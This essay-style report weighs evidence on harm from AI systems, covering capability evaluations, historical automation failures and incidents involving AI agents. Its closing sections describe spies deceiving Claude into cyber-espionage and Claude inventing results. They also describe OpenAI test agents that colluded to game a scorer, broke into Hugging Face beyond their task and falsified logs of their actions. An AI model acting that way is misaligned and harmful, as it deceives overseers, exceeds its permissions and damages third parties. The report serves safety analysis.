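Developers also use outside tools to make up for abilities a model lacks. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding false memories, so developers connect models like it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. But it makes little difference to someone using a model to cause harm whether a fact came from the model or from a search engine.

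*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies another limit of the scores. The definition behind them leaves out the ability to act independently and does not make clear whether a performance should count if a person had to prompt for it. A system that needs prompting could still be dangerous, because a malicious user would willingly write the prompts.

### Beginners in a laboratory

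Uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured it in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

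Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, but trained them only in safety.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

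With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled a beginner's odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only 36% of the time. They had expected far more people to succeed, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them.

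Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that a beginner with a language model was 1.3 times as likely to complete the central sequence as one without, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4 times. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of people without them. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. This group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

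Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biology, but the models could not supply manual skill or a trained eye. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. The models were also unreliable at one of the harder tasks, analysing genetic sequences, and often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The beginners often could not catch these mistakes, though a specialist might have.

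So the beginner had to make up for what the AI system lacked, and mostly failed. The trial was easier than a real attempt in two ways. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

In other respects, the trial may understate the danger. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors. Participants had only eight weeks to learn laboratory work, while someone determined to cause harm could continue for years. The trial also tested only beginners, whereas the malicious expert in Transformer's example would already have the practical skills.

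In the summer of 2025, an AI system could not give beginners everything an expert has for this kind of work. This result counts against one assumption in the earlier example about millions of potential attackers, which was that an AI system could do so.

### An attack on a simulated network

Software requires no manual skill, so a language model can do more of the work itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

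AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete attack by any model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Complete attacks | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | April |
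| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, so it must have averaged about 18 in the seven that failed. An intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may already have done a lot of damage.

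The newer version succeeded twice as often, which a small improvement at each step could explain. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96% at each step to complete three attacks in ten, and about 98% to complete six in ten.

The newer version also completed three of ten attacks on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. No model had completed that range before. The first version had failed there, getting stuck on the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part.

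In these tests, the models could find weaknesses and combine many small successes into a long attack. AISI's staff directed the models to attack and gave them access to the network.

The test networks had no active defenders and lacked some of the security software that companies normally use. The models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but does not claim to know how it would perform against well-defended ones.

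Defenders could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. If they had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps, the attack would escape notice only about 19% of the time. A model that completes six attacks in ten without defenders would then complete just over one in ten. The 5% is invented, and incidents on real systems are better evidence of how agents fare against real defences.

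AISI's token limits also held the models back. It allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attack and expects that Mythos Preview would have done better with more. In a separate set of shorter tests, it allowed only 2.5 million. Within this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

These models did better when they could write more, as Astra did at its higher effort settings, so an owner willing to wait may get a stronger attacker from the same model.

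### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down machine

A machine that depends on people may have to persuade them, as Vinge's captive would have had to persuade its guard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most experiments, a participant rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

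To find people who could beat the AI, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the best tenth to compete against it. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of these debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

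| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. In a separate experiment, they and the AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

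The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then made it write replies of about that length and wait about as long before sending them, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

This is the only one of the four tests in which researchers deliberately slowed the machine. It shows that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say in a short conversation. The normal AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

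The experiment changed both the delay and the length of the messages, so it cannot show the effect of the delay alone. The slowed AI was also no slower than a person. It still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a company could run thousands of copies of it at once.

The machine could argue, but it had no way to reach an audience or keep its attention. The researchers supplied the participants and paid them about £12 an hour. Outside an experiment, most people would not spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues add that someone the listener already trusts, such as a friend or a doctor, might be much more persuasive than the strangers in their study.

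Most of the AI's effect on people's opinions also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A plan that requires someone to open a door today could still succeed, but one that needs a loyal helper for a year would require many more conversations, and the study does not show whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

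### Authority over nuclear weapons

An institution can also give a machine power without being tricked into it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested what language models might do with such power by making them leaders of rival nuclear states in a simulated crisis. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program also created accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only that model about the change.

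Each model played 14 sides, because a game against itself counts twice. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Used nuclear weapons on the battlefield | Reached the level of threatening all-out attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

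Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it only through accidents, both times after choosing an extreme step. Once, it ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited, and the program turned this into full nuclear war. A more cautious choice would have left a larger margin for error.

The list of actions included eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model used any of them, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

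GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it played six sides, used nuclear weapons as one of them, and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it played eight sides, used nuclear weapons as all of them, and won three quarters of its games against the other models. Someone who tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safe to put in charge. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

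The models were clever enough to build reputations for honesty and then exploit them, and they usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but they lacked judgment about when to give way. The game gave them the power to act, which only a government could do in reality.

The games probably overstate how readily a model would start a nuclear war. The models were playing characters in a fictional crisis, and some of those characters were inclined to take risks. The game also rewarded winning, and nobody could die. Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison. However, he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

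Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often any of this would happen, but they show that models can behave very differently in situations that look similar. This makes it seriously difficult to decide how much authority to delegate to them. Defence ministries are exploring AI mainly as an adviser, so a person would normally still make the decision. But an adviser that never recommends a concession could still do harm if the person usually follows its advice.

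### The same tests at a slower speed

All four tests used partial systems that were at least as fast as a person at the task, even when Hackenburg and colleagues added delays. The results are therefore weak evidence about slow machines, but the rules of each test give some idea of how much worse a slow machine would have done.

Slowness would not have hurt a model in AISI's simulated network, because the test limited tokens rather than time and nobody was looking for the intruder. A model that took a month over the 32 steps could have achieved the same result if it had some way to remember what it had already done, which the forgetful program does not have. The deadlines in Payne's games counted turns, so a model could have thought for a week about each move and still met them, but a real nuclear crisis would not allow such delays.

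A very slow machine could not have persuaded anyone by text message, because the platform ended a conversation if either side was silent for four minutes. If the forgetful program took thirty times as long to write as the debaters, it would need about 48 minutes for each reply. It might do better by letter, because people expect to wait for letters and it could write as much as it liked.

In the laboratory, participants sent the models an average of 23 questions a day, or about one every ten minutes. If each answer had taken an hour, they could have asked only four in a session. This would have been a nuisance for beginners who needed constant help, but someone whose cells took several days to grow could have waited for a good answer without losing much time.

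AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during an attack. Researchers could use artificial delays, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, to run the same model against these defenders at several speeds and measure how much slowing it down helps them. The slowest runs should last weeks, because a one-day test would make any slow attacker look harmless.

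## Harm done by simple automation and by slow organisations

Programs far simpler than any language model have done damage faster than people could respond. Official investigators have reconstructed several of these failures, parts of them second by second.

### The worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet, which then linked just over 60,000 machines. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how this worm spread. It exploited one flaw in the software that delivered mail and another in a program that looked up users' details. It also guessed passwords and used arrangements that let people on one "trusted" computer log in to another without a password. It could do almost nothing else, but it kept copying itself until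 the computers slowed down or stopped.

The first reports of the worm came at 9 p.m. US Eastern time, and by early morning it had reached thousands of machines. By late the next night, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published fixes for both flaws. Most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening, two days after it appeared.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from an estimate that the worm had reached a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a proportion someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million.

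Nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole, and this slowed the response. According to GAO, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and many resorted to telephones and fax machines. Some sites protected themselves by disconnecting, which also cut them off from news about the repairs.

Once people understood the worm, they could defeat it easily because it could not look for a new way in, as human intruders could. Over the next two months, human intruders entered several internet sites through a known flaw. In one case the manufacturer had not supplied a fix, and in another the site had not installed it. The intruders did not need to be quick, and something as slow as the forgetful program might have got in the same way.

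The worm did no lasting damage, more because Morris had not written it to harm files than because of anything defenders did. Computer experts told GAO that, with a few changes, it could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without anyone noticing.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

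MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes a group of mutual funds that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose price follows an index of large American companies. The seller used a program whose only rule was to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. The program ignored the price and how quickly the sale was going.

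The rule is sensible as long as high volume means there are many willing buyers. That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They bought some of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand, and its rule required it to sell another 2,400 contracts in response to those trades alone.

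| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade mainly with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling, in a rising market |
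| About 3:00 | Most shares are back to normal prices |

During the five-second stop, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The stop was too short for a person to investigate anything, but long enough for some of the selling pressure to ease and for more buyers to come forward.

Pauses also made matters worse that afternoon. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Firms that went back to trading by hand could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that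 evening.

Nanex, a company that analyses market data, disputed the official account. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012), Nanex argued that the selling program did not push the price down, because it waited for buyers to accept its offers and made most of its sales after the low point. Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the data that traders received. The official figures support Nanex's point about timing, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and made more than half of its sales later. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause.

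The same seller had sold a similar quantity within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May, and no crash followed. This suggests that a slower sale was safer, although traders on 6 May were already nervous about Greek debt before the sale began.

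### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a program left behind on one computer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, it installed new router software on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

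The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. But in 2005 programmers had moved the part that kept count, and nobody tested the function afterwards. When 212 small orders reached the server on the morning of 1 August, it kept sending new orders for each of them. It made some four million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

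Knight's staff could have prevented this. Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, another Knight system sent them 97 e-mails that named the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alarms and staff did not usually read them.

Senior staff noticed a huge position building up when the market opened, but it was in an account that combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly trace its source. The router kept trading while they looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, and those servers began running the old function too. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system.

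Measured against the condition for control, Knight noticed the problem quickly but took far too long to decide what to do. If the router had been thirty times slower, it would have needed more than three trading days to make the same trades, and Knight would have lost about $15 million in the first 45 minutes, assuming the same loss per trade. Staff would probably have found the fault that day.

But a slower router would not have made Knight quicker to correct its own faults. The firm had left the faulty function in place for seven years. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it accidentally traded on test data, and the SEC found that it had responded only by preventing that exact mistake from recurring.

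### Crashes shorter than a reaction

Some price movements are over before anyone could respond. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that markets behave differently at speeds where people can no longer intervene. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports a search of share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. The search found 18,520, or about 12 per trading day.

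For comparison, the researchers say that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that people often need a second to notice something and react. The sizes of the events that lasted more than a second followed a familiar statistical pattern, but the pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events. They took this as a sign that only machines were setting the price in those shorter events.

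Johnson and colleagues' explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple. In their model, each program looks only at whether the last *m* price changes were up or down, which allows 2^(*m* + 1) different strategies. If *m* is 3, 100 traders share 16 strategies, about six to each. Traders with the same strategy buy or sell together without intending to, and the price jumps. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and few traders share one. Price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders in the crowded market, but only in proportion to the square root of that number in the uncrowded one. If the model is right, these programs are partial minds partly because their speed leaves no time to process more information.

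Golub and colleagues give a simpler explanation. They studied 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months and attributed 68% of them to a type of order that an exchange carries out immediately, even if another exchange offers a better price. American rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a large order of this type could use up one exchange's good offers and continue through much worse ones while better offers were available elsewhere.

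Johnson and colleagues had argued against blaming a rule about falling prices, because sudden rises were about as common as sudden falls. That argument doesn't count against Golub and colleagues' explanation, which accounts for rises and falls equally well.

*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the mini flash crashes it studied. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended this work to 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Many happened just after the main trading session began or ended, when few orders were waiting and one new order could move the price a long way. Henrichs and colleagues think it makes no difference whether a person or a program places that order, but they don't rule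 out other causes.

Nobody disputes how short the events are, but the later studies are better evidence about their causes because they look at the orders and price quotes within each event, whereas Johnson and colleagues' model mainly reproduces the overall pattern. A single clumsy order can evidently move a price too quickly for anyone to react, even without many programs acting together.

Johnson and colleagues also suggested that the events might be connected with the financial crisis of 2008, since the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial institutions. But Braun and colleagues found that large orders become more common in a crisis, so the crisis may have caused the events. Each event does little harm by itself. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* points out that these events directly affect only single shares and that many traders no longer track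 them.

### Stopping the clock

None of these failures became a catastrophe. The programs could only copy themselves or trade, and exchanges could cancel the worst of the trades. Exchanges can also pause trading for every program. After the 2010 crash, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. The SEC approved one that June. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule, under which all American exchanges stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

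A trading halt pauses the harm while people notice the problem and decide what to do. It works because every trade has to go through an exchange, which can stop trading without understanding the faulty program or knowing whose it is. But the halt has to cover every exchange, or the program can keep trading on another one. Nobody had this kind of control over the internet in 1988, when each site could do little more than cut itself off.

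People also have to choose the trigger in advance, and they may choose badly. The market-wide halts that existed in 2010 did not take effect on 6 May. A trigger based on prices would also have protected Knight poorly. Knight was building up unwanted positions in 154 stocks, but the SEC lists 37 that moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. A limit on what the firm could owe or own would have worked better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the router.

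### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Missiles from America would take about half an hour to arrive, and nobody could pause them in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had also detected nothing. He was right, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

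The warning system was fast but very narrow. It could detect something that looked like a launch, but it contained no information about how a war might begin, which Petrov knew something about. Waiting also helped him, since radar would have picked up real missiles as they came closer.

If the Soviet Union had given the satellite system authority to launch missiles, a reflection could have started a nuclear war, even with the system no more intelligent than it was. Dennett feared this situation when he wrote about giving authority to clueless machines. It is harder to say what would have happened if Petrov had reported the warning as real, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have waited for the radar.

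People with plenty of time can still make mistakes. Less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, Soviet air defences tracked an off-course South Korean airliner, on and off, for more than two hours. Commanders took it for an American spy plane and ordered a pilot to shoot it down, killing all 269 people on board. So putting a slow human decision between a machine and a weapon isn't enough. Petrov had evidence that did not come from the satellites, and he was willing to contradict their warning. An officer with only that warning would have been much less useful, however long he had to think.

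### Corporations as slow machines

All the automated failures so far involved machines quicker than people. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross gave corporations as an example of agents that do harm slowly. In a talk in Leipzig in December 2017, he described them as a very old and slow form of artificial intelligence and compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal.

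A company can pursue profit even if few of its employees care much about profit for its own sake. It follows written procedures, replaces staff who leave, and may take years over a decision that one person could make in an afternoon. If a harmful product makes money, the company has a reason to keep selling it and to oppose laws against it.

Leaded petrol is a good example, though not one of Stross's. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Public health experts warned in 1925 that the exhaust would slowly poison the public. The United States did not start to phase it out until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Even if that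 figure is several times too high, leaded petrol did far more harm than the worm or the trading programs.

The harm from leaded petrol unfolded slowly enough for people to follow. They noticed the danger within two years but took decades to decide and act, partly because the companies defended the product and drivers benefited from it. Similar interests could protect the forgetful program. If it decided pension claims badly but saved the ministry money, the ministry would have a reason to keep it, and each wrongly refused pensioner would have to fight the decision alone.

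But the comparison with AI has a serious weakness, because companies consist of people, who have whole minds. If a company needs a chemist or a lobbyist, it can hire one. It can also own property, sign contracts and go to court, and it keeps these powers when its founders die. A machine would have these legal powers only if people granted them or acted on its behalf. The history of companies therefore shows that slowness doesn't prevent great harm, but it is almost no evidence of whether a mind with missing abilities could cause such harm.

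A defender of Stross might answer that an organisation can be less capable than its members. Anyone at Knight could have read the 97 e-mails, but the firm did not act on them. In that sense, an organisation made of whole minds can have gaps too. The gap at Knight made an accident more likely, but it gave the firm no extra power to pursue its aims. By contrast, the companies that sold leaded petrol for decades needed skilled chemists, lawyers and salesmen.

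## What AI agents have done on real systems

In several known cases since 2025, AI agents have broken into the computers of real organisations. Spies directed the agents in one case. In others, a company was testing its own models, which went far beyond the test. These agents were fast but had only partial intelligence, unlike the companies that sold leaded petrol, which were slow but employed people with full human intelligence.

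### Spies and their assistant

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that an espionage group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

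The operators chose the targets and built the software that ran Claude. They also had to deceive Claude, because Anthropic trains it to refuse such work. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

Claude explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and use a way in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to decide what to steal.

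Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it reported important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic regards this unreliability as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It hindered the operators but did not stop them, because trying a password quickly shows whether it works.

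The group's software also kept written records of what Claude had found and done, so an attack could continue over several days or pass to another team. A spy could keep the same kind of records for the forgetful program.

If Claude had been thirty times slower, a stage that took it one to four hours would have taken one to five days. Spies who hope to stay in a network for months could accept that delay, but Anthropic spent ten days investigating the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. In that time, one slow copy could have finished two to eight such stages, compared with 60 to 240 at normal speed, so the same response would have limited a slow attacker much more.

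Anthropic is the only source for these figures. It could see only what the group did with Claude, and it did not name the victims. It also had a commercial reason to emphasise Claude's abilities, since it recommends in the same document that defenders use AI.

### A test that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

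Many of the tasks may be impossible because the weakness cannot be used in the way the task requires. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions.

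OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a service that supplied them with software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

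Within hours of setting up this message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its secret answers. They could have submitted those answers, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each one. METR understands that OpenAI had not included this check. The agents spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate and broke into Hugging Face as part of that effort.

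OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. The outside investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. The investigators base this on about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions, though they relied heavily on AI to read them.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the agents made Hugging Face's servers reveal private information, and about eleven and a half hours later they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to parts of several computer clusters.

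The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. The company also reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no tampering with the public models and data on its site.

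Schneier on Security raises the question of how this differs from the worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. One difference is that the worm posed little further threat to a site that had repaired its software, whereas the agents could look for a new way out when people closed the old one. OpenAI rebuilt the software service on 6 July after an earlier takeover, blocking the weakness that the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about two days after the repair, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown weakness.

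### Seven hundred agents sharing notes

The agents shared what they found, so each could start from the furthest point any of them had reached. This made them more dangerous than 700 separate attackers. One agent found the credentials, others reproduced a method of getting data out of Hugging Face, and another was the first to run commands on its servers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires three discoveries and that each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a 1 in 125 million chance of making all three. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still only about 1 in 180,000. If they share their discoveries, the chance that somebody makes a given one is

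1 − (499/500)^700,

or about 75%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 43%.

The calculation assumes that the agents' chances of success are independent, which overstates what copies of the same model can do. But it shows that copies sharing a notebook can do things that the same number of isolated copies almost never could. A shared notebook would help slow machines too, since its benefit does not depend on how fast they write in it.

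The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the group. In one experiment, an agent set up a program to report back on how the scorer handled its task, then submitted the task.

METR thinks the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents sometimes had conflicts over shared equipment, and some of their projects may only have distracted them.

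### What limited the damage

The agents had enough access to do much more harm than they did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. As with the worm, the damage stayed small partly because nobody was trying to destroy anything. Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

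The agents also depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The outside investigators do not know why. The attack slowed afterwards, partly because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

Stopping the agents did not remove the secret keys and instructions they had left in the software service. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found them. Although these agents had no memory of the earlier attack, the keys and instructions were enough for them to regain administrator access to the service. An organisation that shuts down an agent without memory would also have to find any notes it left behind.

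The agents were also unreliable, and some crashed their own machines while trying to tamper with the records of their actions. Others learned to make a record show one command while they ran another, and the investigators found such false entries in about 7% of the records. All the false entries they found were small, easily noticed tests, though they may have missed more skilful ones. By 13 July, the agents had not found a way to alter the older records that worried them most.

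OpenAI writes that the group completed its objectives. The agents did break into Hugging Face, but METR found that they never achieved their larger aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer. They failed even though they already had the answers and nobody was checking how they had obtained them. Although they were very skilled at attacking computers, they did not find out that the attack was unnecessary.

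The agents also made little effort to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the investigator from Redwood, describes one of the worst attempts the team found, in which an agent proposed a malicious change to a program and gave it a misleading description. OpenAI also reports that an agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code on 13 July. The change never became part of the program, but Hugging Face's automatic checks had already run some of the agent's code. Reviewing every change can keep a bad one out of the finished product, but it can't undo what a computer did before the review.

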